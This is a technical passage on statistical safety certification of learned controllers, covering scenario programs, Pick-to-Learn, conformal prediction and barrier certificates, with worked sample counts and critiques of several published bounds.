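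The size of T is the right number because T alone reproduces the network exactly. Deleting any of the 990 samples and rerunning the loop changes nothing, since none of them was the worst failure in any round. Every round picks the same sample as before, so T grows in the same order, training produces the same weights, and the loop stops at the same point.

The leave-one-out argument for convex programs also applies here, with the average size of T in place of d, because a network trained without one sample can fail on that sample only if the sample belongs to the T of the full run. If T contains about ten of the 1,001 samples on average, the average violation probability is at most about 1%. The 3.8% figure is higher because it has to hold for all but one in a million batches of data.

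The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of weights, and training doesn't have to reach an optimum. Retraining can start from the previous network and take only a few gradient steps, since the result is still a function of the samples in T and their order. If training involves randomness, the engineer has to fix the random seed. The final controller may fail on some samples in T, because the count already includes them.

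An engineer can also stop the loop early and add the remaining failures to the count. With ten samples in T and five failures among the others, s is 15 and ε rises to 0.047. Any samples used to build the initial controller are not counted in N.

The method has two drawbacks. The first is computing time, because the loop retrains after every pick, although Paccagnan and colleagues note that it can add several samples per round with a similar guarantee. The second is that an engineer who tries many network sizes or learning rates on the same data has to divide β among the attempts. For a hundred attempts, this raises ε only from 0.038 to 0.044 at s = 10, but the calculation assumes that the settings were listed in advance. If the engineer instead chooses each setting after seeing the previous results, the samples influence the design in a way that T doesn't reflect.

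### What it delivers in control problems

Paccagnan and colleagues tested Pick-to-Learn on a simulated drone that must reach a target region within 64 time steps while avoiding obstacles in gusty wind. With N = 50 recorded wind sequences and β = 0.008, Pick-to-Learn certified on average that the drone completes its mission with probability above 64%. The established method for such tasks, which builds a set of models meant to contain the true dynamics and plans for the worst of them, certified 38%.

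Pick-to-Learn used the same model-based planner as its training algorithm. It could run the planner with much looser internal safety margins because the guarantee no longer depended on the models being right. This produced better controllers and better certificates, especially when there were few wind sequences to learn from.

A mission success rate of 64% is still a weak guarantee. It corresponds to a T of six or seven wind sequences. But with only 50 runs, even a controller that needed no training samples could not have been guaranteed a rate above about 87%.

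In a smaller test, a controller with two parameters had to keep a cost below a threshold. With 128 samples and β = 0.01, the certified ε averaged 0.294, while the true violation probability was 0.164. A PAC-Bayes bound, which starts from a prior distribution over controllers, gave 0.353. Paccagnan and colleagues also certified a neural network that steers two robots through a narrow opening without collision.

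The size of T depends on the task. Rickard and colleagues, whose training algorithm builds its subset similarly, found that the subset need not grow with the state dimension. A low-dimensional system whose trajectories pass close to the unsafe region can need more samples than a high-dimensional one whose trajectories all head away from it.

### VC dimension and held-out tests

An older approach measures the flexibility of the whole class of controllers that training selects from. It uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of scenarios on which controllers in the class can produce every possible pattern of safe and unsafe outcomes. A bound based on the VC dimension holds for all controllers in the class at once, however the engineer chose among them.

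That generality requires many samples. In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth showed that, for a class of VC dimension D, a controller that is safe on all N samples has a violation probability of at most ε if N is at least (8D/ε) · log₂(13/ε), ignoring a term for the confidence parameter β that is much smaller here. If D were 4,096, the number of weights between the two layers of a small controller, guaranteeing ε = 0.01 would take about 34 million samples. Paccagnan and colleagues consider such bounds too loose for safety-critical control.

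At the other extreme, a held-out test gives a bound that does not depend on how the controller was produced. The engineer trains on part of the data by any method and counts failures on the rest. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* gives an example in which a design fails 10 of 100 tests. With β = 10^-6, the certified ε is 0.3045, about three times the observed failure rate.

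When the amount of data is fixed, samples held back for testing can't be used for training. Suppose an engineer splits 1,000 scenarios evenly between training and testing. The certified ε is 0.027 if the network passes all 500 tests and 0.050 if it fails five. Pick-to-Learn certifies 0.038 from the same 1,000 scenarios if T ends up with ten samples, so neither method is always better. Pick-to-Learn certifies a lower ε than a test with no failures on half the data only if T has four samples or fewer, but it can use all 1,000 scenarios for training.

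Testing on fresh runs makes more sense when a simulator can supply them at will. Certifying ε = 0.01 takes 1,375 fresh runs without a failure, whereas Pick-to-Learn with ten samples in T would need about 3,900. Pick-to-Learn makes more sense when each sample is expensive, as with flight tests.

For convex programs, *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds* derives a certificate from both the number of support constraints and the number of failed tests. This certificate is never worse than the one from support constraints alone.

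### Conformal prediction as a scenario program

Conformal prediction also splits the data, but it returns a margin instead of a verdict. The engineer trains a network on one part of the data, for example to predict where the pedestrian will be in one second. For each of N further samples, the calibration data, the engineer computes a score R_i, here the prediction error in metres. The margin the car leaves around the predicted position is a high quantile of these scores.

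This is the one-variable scenario program with discarded samples. Fix a number k, delete the k largest scores, and

minimise q subject to R_i ≤ q for the remaining N − k scores.

The solution is the (k + 1)-th largest score. Assume that the scores vary continuously, so that there are no ties. A new score exceeds q exactly when it is among the k + 1 largest of all N + 1 scores, old and new together. If the scores are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so the probability is

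(k + 1)/(N + 1).

Lindemann and colleagues state the conformal rule in terms of a target ε. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, this is the 951st score, so k = 49 and the probability is 50/1,001, just under 5%.

If the samples are independent, the earlier proof for one variable also gives a PAC version. The only change is that up to k of the N scores, instead of none, may lie above the level that a new score exceeds with probability ε, so

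Pr[ V(q) > ε ] = Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i).

Campi and Garatti's general bound for discarded samples has an extra factor of C(k + d − 1, k), which equals one when d = 1. The bound also requires the solution to violate every deleted sample, which holds here because the engineer deletes the largest scores.

With k = 49 scores deleted, the margin fails 5% of the time on average, but the certified ε at β = 10^-6 is 0.089. To certify 5% at that confidence, the engineer can delete at most 20 scores, which raises the margin from the 951st smallest score to the 980th.

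O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, worked out this correspondence in both directions. To go from conformal prediction back to scenario programs, they score each sample by the value of its constraint function at the program's solution. For fully supported convex programs, the conformal guarantee then becomes the leave-one-out bound d/(N + 1).

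They also point out an easy mistake when using the correspondence. The engineer has to fix k before looking at the scores, but earlier work on neural networks that compute safe sets chose it afterwards. An engineer who wants to choose k after seeing the scores can divide β among the candidate values beforehand.

*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) extends the link to convex and nonconvex programs with several variables and discarded samples. If a new sample violates the solution, the algorithm would have either discarded that sample or used it to determine the solution had it been included in the run. The average violation probability is therefore at most (k + s)/(N + 1), where k samples are discarded and at most s determine the solution. Calafiore gives no PAC bound at this level of generality.

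The data must still be split, because the one-variable program accounts only for the fitting of q, so the network that produces the scores must not have seen the calibration samples. Paccagnan and colleagues compared the methods directly in a benchmark that involved drawing a region that contains the final state of an oscillating system. All methods had 2,000 samples, β = 0.01 and a certified ε of about 0.034. The typical region had an area of 0.36 with Pick-to-Learn and 0.41 with either conformal prediction or a held-out test, even though the latter two were given the best of nine ways to split the data.

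A controller that plans ahead needs a separate margin, and so a separate variable, for each future step. Calafiore calibrates each margin separately and adds up the ε and β values, which is valid even when the errors at different steps depend on one another. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) instead fits all the margins together in one scenario program with discarded samples, and the number of margins replaces d.

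## Which event the certificate covers: states, single steps or whole runs

The scenario theorem limits the probability that a new sample breaks the constraint, so the meaning of ε depends on what the engineer counted as one sample. For barrier certificates, a sample can be a state, a single step or a whole run. The formulas for N are the same in all three cases, but the guarantees are very different.

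| One sample | Where it comes from | What ε bounds |
|---|---|---|
| A state x | A distribution ν that the engineer picks, usually uniform | The ν-probability of the states where the condition fails |
| A transition from x to x′ | x from ν, then one step of the closed loop | The probability that a state from ν is followed by a step that breaks the condition |
| A whole rollout | The rollout distribution P_π | The probability that a new run breaks the condition at any of its H steps |

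Only the last row involves P_π, the distribution that decides how often the controller fails in use.

### The doorway

A delivery robot carries parcels from one room to another through the only door. States in which it is in the doorway make up 0.5% of its state space. An engineer samples states uniformly, fits a barrier certificate and certifies that the no-crossing condition fails on at most 1% of states. Suppose this bound holds, and the failing states are the doorway states plus another 0.5% elsewhere.

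A barrier proves a run safe only if the condition holds at every state the run visits. Every run passes through the doorway, where the condition fails, so this barrier cannot prove any run safe. The value ε = 0.01 is correct whether the robot always gets through unharmed or always hits the frame.

With a doorway this large, about seven of 1,375 uniform samples would fall inside it, and only one batch in a thousand would miss it. But a region's share of the volume shrinks quickly as the dimension grows. In a six-dimensional state space, a region that spans a tenth of the range of each coordinate fills one millionth of the volume. A batch of 1,375 samples misses it 99.9% of the time, even though every run may pass through it.

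To turn a bound on states into a bound on runs, the engineer has to know how much the distribution of states in a run differs from the sampling distribution ν. Suppose that at every step the run is at most c times as likely to be in any region as a sample from ν is. Then the probability that the run is at a failing state at any given step is at most cε, where ε is the bound on the probability that a state sampled from ν fails. If ν puts 0.5% of its samples in the doorway and the robot is certain to be there at some step, c is at least 200. With ε = 0.01, the bound is then at least 2, which is useless because a probability is never more than 1.

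### A margin for the states between samples

If the condition holds at every state, it doesn't matter which states the runs visit. The condition can be written as g(x) ≤ 0, where g has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that its values at two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. If g is at most −Lr at a sampled state, it is at most zero at every state within distance r. The condition therefore holds everywhere if every state is within distance r of a sample where g is at most −Lr.

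The number of samples this takes grows exponentially with dimension. If we divide a unit cube in n dimensions into cells of side 0.1, two points in the same cell are at most 0.1√n apart, so the margin has to be 0.1√n · L. If the engineer fixed g beforehand and g is positive at some state, then g fails to meet the margin at every point in that state's cell. It can pass the test only if no sample lands in that cell, which has probability (1 − 0.1^n)^N. Reducing this probability to β = 10^-6 takes roughly 1,400 samples in two dimensions and 14 million in six.

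If the engineer fits g to the samples, the failing cell may be any cell the samples missed, so every cell needs a sample. That raises the required number of samples to about 1,830 and 28 million. The margin also grows with dimension, from 0.14L to 0.24L, and there may be no barrier that satisfies it.

Chen, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Safe Controller Synthesis for Deterministic Systems*, describe how to combine the margin with a scenario program. The program minimises a number K that is at least as large as g at every sample, so a negative K gives a margin. The scenario theorem limits the probability of the region where g exceeds K to ε, so that region can't contain a ball whose probability is above ε. If r is the radius at which even the least likely ball has probability ε, then every state is within about r of one where g is at most K. If K + Lr ≤ 0, the condition holds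 everywhere. The controller is then safe from every starting state with confidence 1 − β, and ε no longer appears in the guarantee.

Chen and colleagues' test problem is to keep a heated room between 23 and 26 °C for five steps. Each sample consists of a temperature and a heater setting, so the sampling space has two dimensions. The existing method needed 2,733,296 samples for 95% confidence. Chen and colleagues took the number of support constraints into account and used 140,000 samples for the design and another 70,000 to test it.

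This was enough in 42 of 100 repetitions. When it fails, the engineer starts again with new samples, so the paper puts the expected total at 500,000 samples. It doesn't adjust β for the restarts. Each attempt has a 5% chance of error, so with 2.4 attempts on average, the overall chance can be as high as 12%.

The method becomes impractical well before six dimensions. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) calculated in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* that, for one four-dimensional system, 10^19 samples would guarantee a confidence of only 10^-30. The engineer also needs a value for L, which depends on dynamics that are supposed to be unknown. If the engineer estimates L from data, the guarantee depends on that estimate.

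### Adding up the steps of a run

A union bound is another way to get from steps to runs. The probability of a failure during a run is at most the sum of the failure probabilities of its H steps. The steps don't have to be independent, but each term must be the failure probability at the state the run has reached at that step. Multiplying a bound on uniformly sampled states by H is therefore wrong, as the doorway example shows.

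A union bound is valid if the samples come from the runs themselves. For example, the engineer can start N fresh runs and pick one step at random from each. Then ε bounds the failure probability averaged over the H steps, and Hε bounds the failure probability of the run. However, this method needs many more runs than testing whole runs does. For H = 100, certifying a run at 1% requires ε = 0.0001 per step, which for a fixed condition takes about 138,000 runs without a failure, compared with 1,375 when testing whole runs.

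A union bound is also valid if the failure probability is at most ε from every state in some set, and a run stays in that set until its first failure. It then doesn't matter which states in the set the run visits.

### One-step certificates for black-box systems

In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) do not use Lipschitz constants, but their guarantee is weaker. They treat both the dynamics and the disturbances as unknown. For each sample, they draw a state uniformly from the safe set and record the state one step later. A scenario program then fits a polynomial barrier with m coefficients and a slack variable that measures the worst violation. They accept the certificate if the slack is zero. The program is linear, so the explicit rule for convex programs applies with d = m + 1.

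This bounds the probability that a random state and a random disturbance together break the condition. Markov's inequality splits the bound in two. If the joint probability is at most a·b, then at most a share a of the states can have a failure probability of b or more. Wu and colleagues choose a = b = 0.05, so ε = 0.0025. With four coefficients and β = 10^-6, the rule gives

N ≥ (2/0.0025) · (ln 10^6 + 5), or 15,053 transitions.

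The certificate then states that from at least 95% of the safe states, the next state is also safe with probability at least 95%.

The barrier is unnecessary for this statement. The program allows all coefficients to be zero, which makes the slack zero whenever no sampled step leaves the safe set. If a sampled step does leave it, no coefficients make the slack zero. The program therefore accepts exactly when the number of unsafe sampled steps is zero. Counting those steps tests an event fixed in advance, for which 5,520 transitions are enough.

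An engineer who can reset the system to a given state can try several disturbances from that state. Wu and colleagues obtain the same 95% and 95% with 45 disturbances from each of 3,764 states, which is a quarter as many states but 169,380 steps in total.

These samples support a stronger statement than the one Wu and colleagues derive. A state with a failure probability of at least 5% has at least a 90% chance of producing a failure in 45 tries. The theorem limits the probability of any failure in 45 tries from a random state to 1%, so at most about 1.1% of states can have a failure probability that high, instead of the 5% they derive. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof is loose at this point.

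Both versions produced a certificate for five of nine test systems. In the other four, some sampled steps left the safe set. For such systems, Wu and colleagues use a barrier whose condition only has to hold on average over the disturbances. This barrier gives each state its own safety probability but requires millions of sampled steps.

The paper proposes reapplying the certificate at every step during operation. It acknowledges that the 95% refers to the volume of the safe set, not to how often the system visits a state, and that the certificate does not guarantee every trajectory. Repeated use therefore guarantees much less than it may seem to. Suppose every run passes through a region that fills 0.01% of the safe set and leaves the safe set from there. With probability 22%, all 15,053 sampled states miss this region, and the certificate is then correct even though every run is unsafe.

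An engineer could instead sample from the states that the controller actually visits, although independent samples would then take a separate run each.

### From one step to k steps

*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a certificate that covers several steps, but the engineer must know the dynamics f exactly. Only the distribution of the disturbances is unknown. Each sample is one disturbance, and its constraint requires the barrier condition to hold under that disturbance at every state in the safe set, not just at a sampled state.

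Call a disturbance harmless if the fitted barrier meets the condition under it at every state. By the scenario theorem, a new disturbance is harmless with probability at least 1 − ε. Let S be the set of states on the safe side of the barrier. A run that starts in S stays there as long as every disturbance is harmless. Since the disturbances are independent, the run stays in S for k steps with probability at least

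(1 − ε)^k.

The confidence remains 1 − β for any k, because all the steps rely on the same bound.

In the first example, with β = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, this guarantees five safe steps with probability 95.1%. In another, ε = 0.05 guarantees three safe steps with probability 85.7%. These horizons are short, since the car from earlier takes five steps in half a second. Over its full 100 steps, ε = 0.01 would guarantee safety with a probability of only 37%.

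To guarantee a 99% probability of safety over 100 steps, ε has to be about 0.0001. In the first example, which uses a degree-four polynomial in two variables with 15 coefficients, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 would raise the number of sampled disturbances from about 4,400 to 436,000. Each disturbance adds a constraint, and the computation at ε = 0.01 already took almost eight minutes.

The guarantee applies only to runs that start in S. In the first example, S fills 65% of the safe region at ε = 0.01, compared with 45% for the best barrier that withstands every possible disturbance. Wu and colleagues found no such set for three of the ten test systems. One of the three was a jet engine model, for which they found none even at ε = 0.99.

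They use sum-of-squares programming to check a condition at every state. This method proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, so their test systems are all polynomial. A neural-network controller generally makes the closed loop non-polynomial, so their computation doesn't carry over directly.

The (1 − ε)^k argument also needs the confidence statement to cover all states at once. Wu and colleagues prove a weaker result for a wider class of barriers, in which the bound for any one state is correct with confidence 1 − β. One batch of samples can then give a correct bound at some states and a false one at others, and a run may move from a state where the bound is correct to one where it is false. They therefore claim only one-step safety for this wider class.

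### Whole runs as samples

Rickard and colleagues take a whole run as one sample. Their certificate is a barrier B in the form of a neural network. B may rise during a run, but the rise in each step must be less than

(lowest value on the unsafe set − highest value on the starting set) / H.

B is therefore still below its lowest unsafe value after H steps, and the run has been safe throughout. A run breaks the constraint if B rises too much in any step. Every unsafe run breaks the constraint, so ε also bounds the probability that a new run is unsafe.

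This needs neither a union bound nor a Lipschitz constant, and the formula for ε does not contain the dimension. The dimension matters only for the conditions on the starting and unsafe sets, which Rickard and colleagues check at a finite number of states that they consider dense enough. In eight dimensions, a grid with ten points per axis has 100 million points.

As in Pick-to-Learn, ε depends on the size of the subset of runs that the training algorithm builds up. If the resulting network still fails on some runs, the algorithm discards the subset, adds its size to the count and trains again on the remaining runs. The table gives average results for 1,000 runs and β = 10^-5, next to the ε obtained by counting unsafe runs.

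| Test system | ε with a neural certificate | ε from counting unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two state variables, every run safe | 0.044 | 0.011 |
| Eight state variables, every run safe | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| Two state variables, about 1.3% of runs unsafe | 0.387 | 0.038 |

The direct count gives a lower ε in every case. It took seconds, while the certificates for the two-variable systems took two hours and nine hours. The certificate for the eight-variable system took only 0.28 seconds because the system's starting and unsafe states are easy to separate. Counting failures is enough for an engineer who only wants to know how often the controller fails. The certificate is worth computing if the engineer also needs a function of the state, for example to design a controller, which Rickard and colleagues plan to do next.

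They also compared their method with the Lipschitz approach on a model of an electric motor with two state variables. The Lipschitz approach used 257,149 pairs of a state and its successor to guarantee, with 99% confidence, that every run is safe. Their method used 1,000 runs to guarantee, with the same confidence, that a new run is safe with probability 99%.

The saving is smaller than it appears from these numbers, since a run contains many pairs, and the guarantee is also weaker. In two dimensions, the extra samples may well be worth it. But the Lipschitz approach is impractical for the four-dimensional system above, where 1,000 runs gave ε = 0.020. It also can't certify a system in which some starting states lead to an unsafe run, whereas whole-run sampling still gives a bound.

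Sampling whole runs also has drawbacks. Each run counts as one sample, however long it is. The bound holds only for one distribution of starting states and only for the first H steps. The data are also tied to the controller that produced them. Chen and colleagues instead sample state-action pairs, which show what the system does whichever controller chose the action, so the same data can be used to design a new controller.

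### Motion between recorded moments

A simulator or a sensor records a run at separate moments, but a real machine moves continuously and can be unsafe between records. Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian at up to 14 metres per second and the gap is recorded ten times per second. Every instant is within 0.05 seconds of a record, so the true gap can be up to 0.7 metres smaller than the smallest recorded one. To guarantee a clearance of one metre, the engineer has to require 1.7 metres in the records. With a hundred records per second, 1.07 metres is enough.

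Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, derive the corresponding margin for a barrier. They limit how fast B may rise along a run, but the records show only its average rate of rise between two moments. The true rate at some instant may be higher. To cover this difference, they require the recorded rate to stay below the limit by

d = τ · M_f · (M_B · L_f + M_f · L_B).

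Here τ is the longest time between consecutive records, M_f is the highest speed at which the state moves, and M_B is the steepest slope of B. L_f and L_B are Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and of the slope of B. The state moves at most τ · M_f between consecutive records, and the expression in brackets limits how much B's rate of rise can change per unit of distance.

The continuous-time version needs Lipschitz constants again, but with much less sampling than before, because the margin only has to cover the time between records. Time has one dimension however many the state has, so halving the margin takes twice as many records per run and no additional runs. The engineer still has to know how fast the dynamics can change, which the discrete-time version did not require.

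For a jet-engine model with two state variables, 1,000 runs gave ε = 0.0149 with 99% confidence in about six minutes. The Lipschitz approach used 257,149 pairs and took 85 minutes, but it guaranteed safety for every starting state with the same confidence. For a four-dimensional system, Rickard and colleagues used 100 runs and obtained ε = 0.21 with β = 10^-5.

### Repeated use

Even a bound on whole runs limits only the probability of failure in a single run. For example, certifying ε = 0.003 per run at β = 10^-6 takes 4,599 runs without a failure. That certificate still allows up to 30 expected failures over 10,000 runs in use, which a fleet with a thousand encounters a day reaches in ten days.

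The figure of 30 doesn't require the runs to be independent, because expected values add either way. Dependence does affect how the failures are spread over time. If ice causes most of them, the fleet may drive for months without a failure and then have dozens in one morning.

The error probability β does not grow with use, because whether the samples gave a correct bound was settled once, before deployment. However, the probability of at least one failure can grow almost in proportion to the number of runs. To keep it below 1% over 10,000 runs, the engineer needs ε = 10^-6 per run, which takes about 13.8 million test runs without a failure.

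## Certifying a learned controller that no longer changes

A neural-network controller with fixed weights is an ordinary function, so it is part of the sampled system, just like a hand-written braking rule. If the rollouts are fresh, the simple test with 1,375 clean runs applies unchanged.

The controller is random because it depends on the training data, the initial weights and the order of the updates, but this doesn't affect the guarantee. For any controller that training might produce, fresh rollouts lead to a false certificate with probability at most β, so the same bound holds on average over all such controllers. A badly trained controller will probably fail the test, but bad training doesn't raise the bound.

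Many training programs rescale each observation by a running mean and spread, which must stay fixed along with the weights. Reinforcement learning often produces a controller that returns a probability for each action. A controller that samples from those probabilities has a different rollout distribution from one that always takes the most likely action, so the engineer has to test the version that will be deployed.

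Several published methods fit a barrier or train a second network in addition to counting failures, and it is worth checking how much this extra work contributes to their guarantees.

### A barrier that doesn't affect the bound

In *PAS*, Singh and Easwaran (2024) used scenario optimisation to certify controllers trained by reinforcement learning on three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent has to reach a goal without entering an ellipse in its way. In the second, a weak car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill without backing up too far. In the third, a cart has to balance a pole while staying within one unit of the centre. For each task, they trained two controllers, one for longer than the other. In the first task, for example, they trained one for 500,000 steps and the other for 100,000.

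Each step in a forbidden region adds a penalty of 10, or 5 for the cart. A run counts as unsafe if its total penalty exceeds 20, with later penalties weighted less. A run can therefore still count as safe if the agent spends two steps inside the ellipse, or if the cart spends four steps out of bounds.

To certify a controller, Singh and Easwaran run it N = 10,000 times, set aside the k unsafe runs and fit a linear barrier B(s) = w·s + b to the states in the remaining runs. Their sign convention is the reverse of the earlier one, so the barrier region consists of the states where B is at least zero. Gradient descent adjusts w and b until the sampled runs no longer step out of this region. They then compute

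ε = (1/N) · [k + ln(1/β) + √(ln²(1/β) + 2k · ln(1/β))].

With β = 10^-5, ln(1/β) is 11.51. The published safety probability for the better navigation controller is 0.997, which four unsafe runs reproduce:

ε = (4 + 11.51 + 14.99) / 10,000 = 0.00305.

The formula uses N, β and k but not w or b, so it gives the same result for a good barrier, a useless barrier or no barrier at all. In an experiment that confirms this, Singh and Easwaran enter k = 100 for the poorly trained navigation controller and get the same high safety probability at every cost threshold, although thousands of the controller's runs were unsafe. They note that such values aren't true guarantees.

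The formula is derived from the discarding theorem, assuming a barrier with at most five parameters. But the full theorem gives a higher ε (0.0036 rather than 0.0032 for five parameters and k = 5), so the formula doesn't fully account for fitting the barrier.

It does account for counting failures. If a controller fails with probability ε, the expected number of failures in N runs is Nε. Chernoff's inequality, a standard bound on such counts, limits the probability of seeing k or fewer failures to

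exp( −(Nε − k)² / (2Nε) ).

Setting this equal to β and solving for ε gives the formula above, which is therefore a valid but slightly loose bound on the probability of an unsafe run, whatever the barrier. The exact count gives a tighter bound, 0.0023 for five failures. The table compares the two bounds for the better-trained controllers.

| Task | Published safety probability | Unsafe runs that reproduce it | Safety probability from the exact count | Unsafe states in the barrier region |
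|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.997 | about 4 | 0.998 | 2,431 |
| Car on a hill | 0.824 | about 1,560 | 0.828 | 9,433 |
| Cart and pole | 0.984 | about 99 | 0.985 | 783 |

### Why the theorem doesn't cover the barrier

The discarding theorem of Campi and Garatti requires convex constraints, a unique solution, and a final solution that violates every discarded sample. The barrier program doesn't ensure any of these.

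The sampled constraint limits the cost that a run collects inside the barrier region. As w and b change, states enter or leave the region one at a time, so this cost is a step function of the parameters. Suppose the cart spends three steps to the left of −1 and three to the right of 1 in the same run. If we ignore the lower weight of later steps, each side adds 15 to the cost. The barrier x + 1 excludes the left side and the barrier 1 − x excludes the right, so the cost inside each region is 15, below the limit of 20. Their average is the constant 1, whose region contains every state, so the cost rises to 30. The constraint therefore isn't convex, since the average of two barriers that satisfy it can violate it.

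The program also has no optimum for gradient descent to find. Once the unsafe runs are gone, every remaining run has a total cost of at most 20, so the cost inside the region is at most 20 for any w and b. The remaining constraints therefore restrict nothing, and the objective improves without limit as b grows. Gradient descent has nothing left to correct once no sampled run leaves the region. Many barriers achieve this, including w = 0 and b = 1, which makes the whole state space the barrier region.

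A barrier that kept every forbidden state out of its region would also satisfy the discarded runs, since none of their cost would fall inside that region. The theorem would then not apply to the kind of barrier the method is meant to find.

With two parameters, the cart's barrier can depend only on position, so it can exclude states beyond one limit but not beyond both. The algorithm adds states to the region at every iteration and never removes any. For the car on the hill, the better controller's region contains 9,433 unsafe states, not many fewer than the 11,218 in the worse controller's region.

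The bound on whole runs still holds, because it depends only on the number of unsafe runs. The cost inside any region is never more than the total cost of the run, so the same ε also applies to the constraint in the barrier program. But there is no guarantee that runs stay in the region, or that a run starting from an arbitrary state in it is safe.

To certify the barrier as well, an engineer can freeze it along with the controller and collect new rollouts. A rollout counts as a failure if it is unsafe or violates the barrier condition at any step. If none of 1,375 rollouts fails, the certificate covers both the controller and the barrier at ε = 0.01 and β = 10^-6.

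### Retraining and certifying again

Prashant and Easwaran retrain a controller on doubtful states. Because the controller takes images as input, they first train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can approximately reconstruct the image from them. They then fit two linear barriers in this compressed space, one strict and one lenient. They call states that only the lenient barrier accepts "tentatively unsafe". The algorithm finds sampled runs that pass through or near such states and continues training from where those runs started.

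In their experiments, the controller trained for 100,000 episodes before this step and 100,000 after it. They used N = 1,000 rollouts and β = 0.001 to compute the bounds (ε₁, ε₂). For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the bounds went from (0.11, 0.41) to (0.09, 0.18), while the average reward on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.62 to 0.94. Continuing ordinary training instead gave (0.20, 0.45). The best competing method, which trains against an adversary of increasing difficulty, reached (0.09, 0.24). For the cart and pole, the bounds went from (0.21, 0.48) to (0.10, 0.15).

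Prashant and Easwaran present ε₁ and ε₂ as a lower and an upper bound on the probability of violating the safety constraints. They compute both from

ε = (1/N) · [k + d − 1 + √(2(k + d − 1) · ln(1/β))],

where d is the number of barrier parameters. This expression is always at least the observed failure rate k/N, so it cannot give a lower bound on the failure probability.

The formula isn't always a valid upper bound either. For k = 0 and d = 1 it gives ε = 0, which would certify a controller as perfectly safe after a single clean run, whereas a thousand clean runs certify only ε = 0.0069. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026), the shorter conference version, credits the formula partly to Singh and Easwaran, but Singh and Easwaran's formula has an additional ln(1/β) outside the square root and (ln(1/β))² inside it. Omitting these terms matters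 less when there are many failures. For 77 failures and d = 1, the formula without them gives 0.110 and the exact count gives 0.107.

ε₂ is harder to interpret. The program for the lenient barrier requires every sampled run to be unsafe, so the safe runs violate its constraints. If ε₂ bounds anything, it is the probability that a new run is safe. Both programs use the same 1,000 runs, and each run violates the constraint of exactly one program. The two violation counts therefore add up to 1,000, so ε₁ + ε₂ must be at least 1. The published pairs for Ant add up to 0.52 and 0.27, so the procedure as printed cannot have produced them.

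Sampling error also can't explain the gap between 0.11 and 0.41. With 1,000 rollouts and an error probability of 0.001 at each end, a confidence interval for the failure probability is at most about 0.1 wide. For 77 failures, it runs from 0.053 to 0.107. The published pairs may still be useful for comparing training methods, but they aren't confidence intervals for a frozen controller.

The retrained controller needs new rollouts whichever formula the engineer uses, since retraining may have introduced failures that the old controller didn't have. The engineer also used the old rollouts to choose starting states for further training, so success from those states is weak evidence of success from others. The new rollouts should start from the states expected in use, not from the difficult ones chosen for training.

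Prashant and Easwaran assume that, for each starting state and a given stage of the controller's training, the sampled rollouts represent those in deployment. This assumption doesn't cover a change in how often each starting state occurs, and it requires the simulator to match the real system.

An engineer may want to repeat this cycle until a controller passes. Each round adds another chance of a false certificate, but correcting for this takes only a modest number of extra runs. Giving round j an error probability of β/(j(j + 1)) keeps the total probability of a false certificate at or below β for any number of rounds, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + ... = 1. At ε = 0.01 and β = 10^-6, the first round then needs 1,444 clean runs and the tenth needs 1,843, compared with 1,375 without the correction. The bound holds even though each controller depends on the results of earlier rounds, as long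 as every round uses fresh rollouts.

### Fitting only the last layer of a network

*Training with Hard Constraints* avoids the convexity problem by fitting only part of a neural certificate with a scenario program. The paper deals with stochastic differential equations, which describe a state that changes continuously under random disturbances. The aim is to bound the probability that the state reaches a goal before entering an unsafe region.

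The certificate is a function V that is never negative. It is at most 1 at every starting state and at least M at every unsafe state, and on average it decreases along a run until the run reaches the goal. A quantity that starts at 1 or less, never becomes negative and decreases on average reaches M with probability at most 1/M. The controller therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/M, which is 95% for M = 20.

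After the initial training of controller and certificate, only the last layer of the certificate remains adjustable. The certificate is then a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state,

V(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + …,

and its average rate of change is a sum of other fixed functions with the same weights. All the conditions are therefore linear in the weights θ and in M. A linear program imposes them at N sampled states and makes M as large as possible.

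The earlier layers don't count towards the number of variables, provided that the sampled states are new. A network with 16 units in the layer before the output has 18 variables: 16 weights, a constant term and M. With N = 100,000 states and β = 10^-9, the paper reports ε = 0.00056, which matches the exact sum for convex programs. With 64 units there are 66 variables and ε is 0.0013. Using a million states reduces both values of ε by a factor of ten.

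The linear program was needed in every experiment, because the certificate from the initial training violated a condition at one or more of the sampled states. By refitting the last layer, the program found a certificate for a system with ten state variables in 9.5 seconds. The stated probability of reaching the goal safely was 0.99994. The paper's other method divides the state space into cells and proves the conditions in each of them. It took almost 32 hours for a system with five state variables, but its 95% guarantee has no exceptions.

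Only one system in this comparison, a pendulum with two state variables, has a learned controller, which is a network with three hidden layers of 64 units. The others, including the one with ten state variables, use the hand-written rule π(x) = −x. The paper also trains controllers and certificates together for systems with up to three state variables, but it certifies those with the cell-based method.

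The samples are also states, not rollouts, and in ten dimensions the conditions can fail over a large region even when ε is small. The paper draws 70% of its samples uniformly from outside the starting, goal and unsafe sets. A region with probability 0.0013 can then fill about 0.19% of the total volume, which is the volume of a box that spans 53% of the range of every coordinate. Such a box could contain the whole region between the starting set and the goal. With a million samples, the box could still span 42% of each range.

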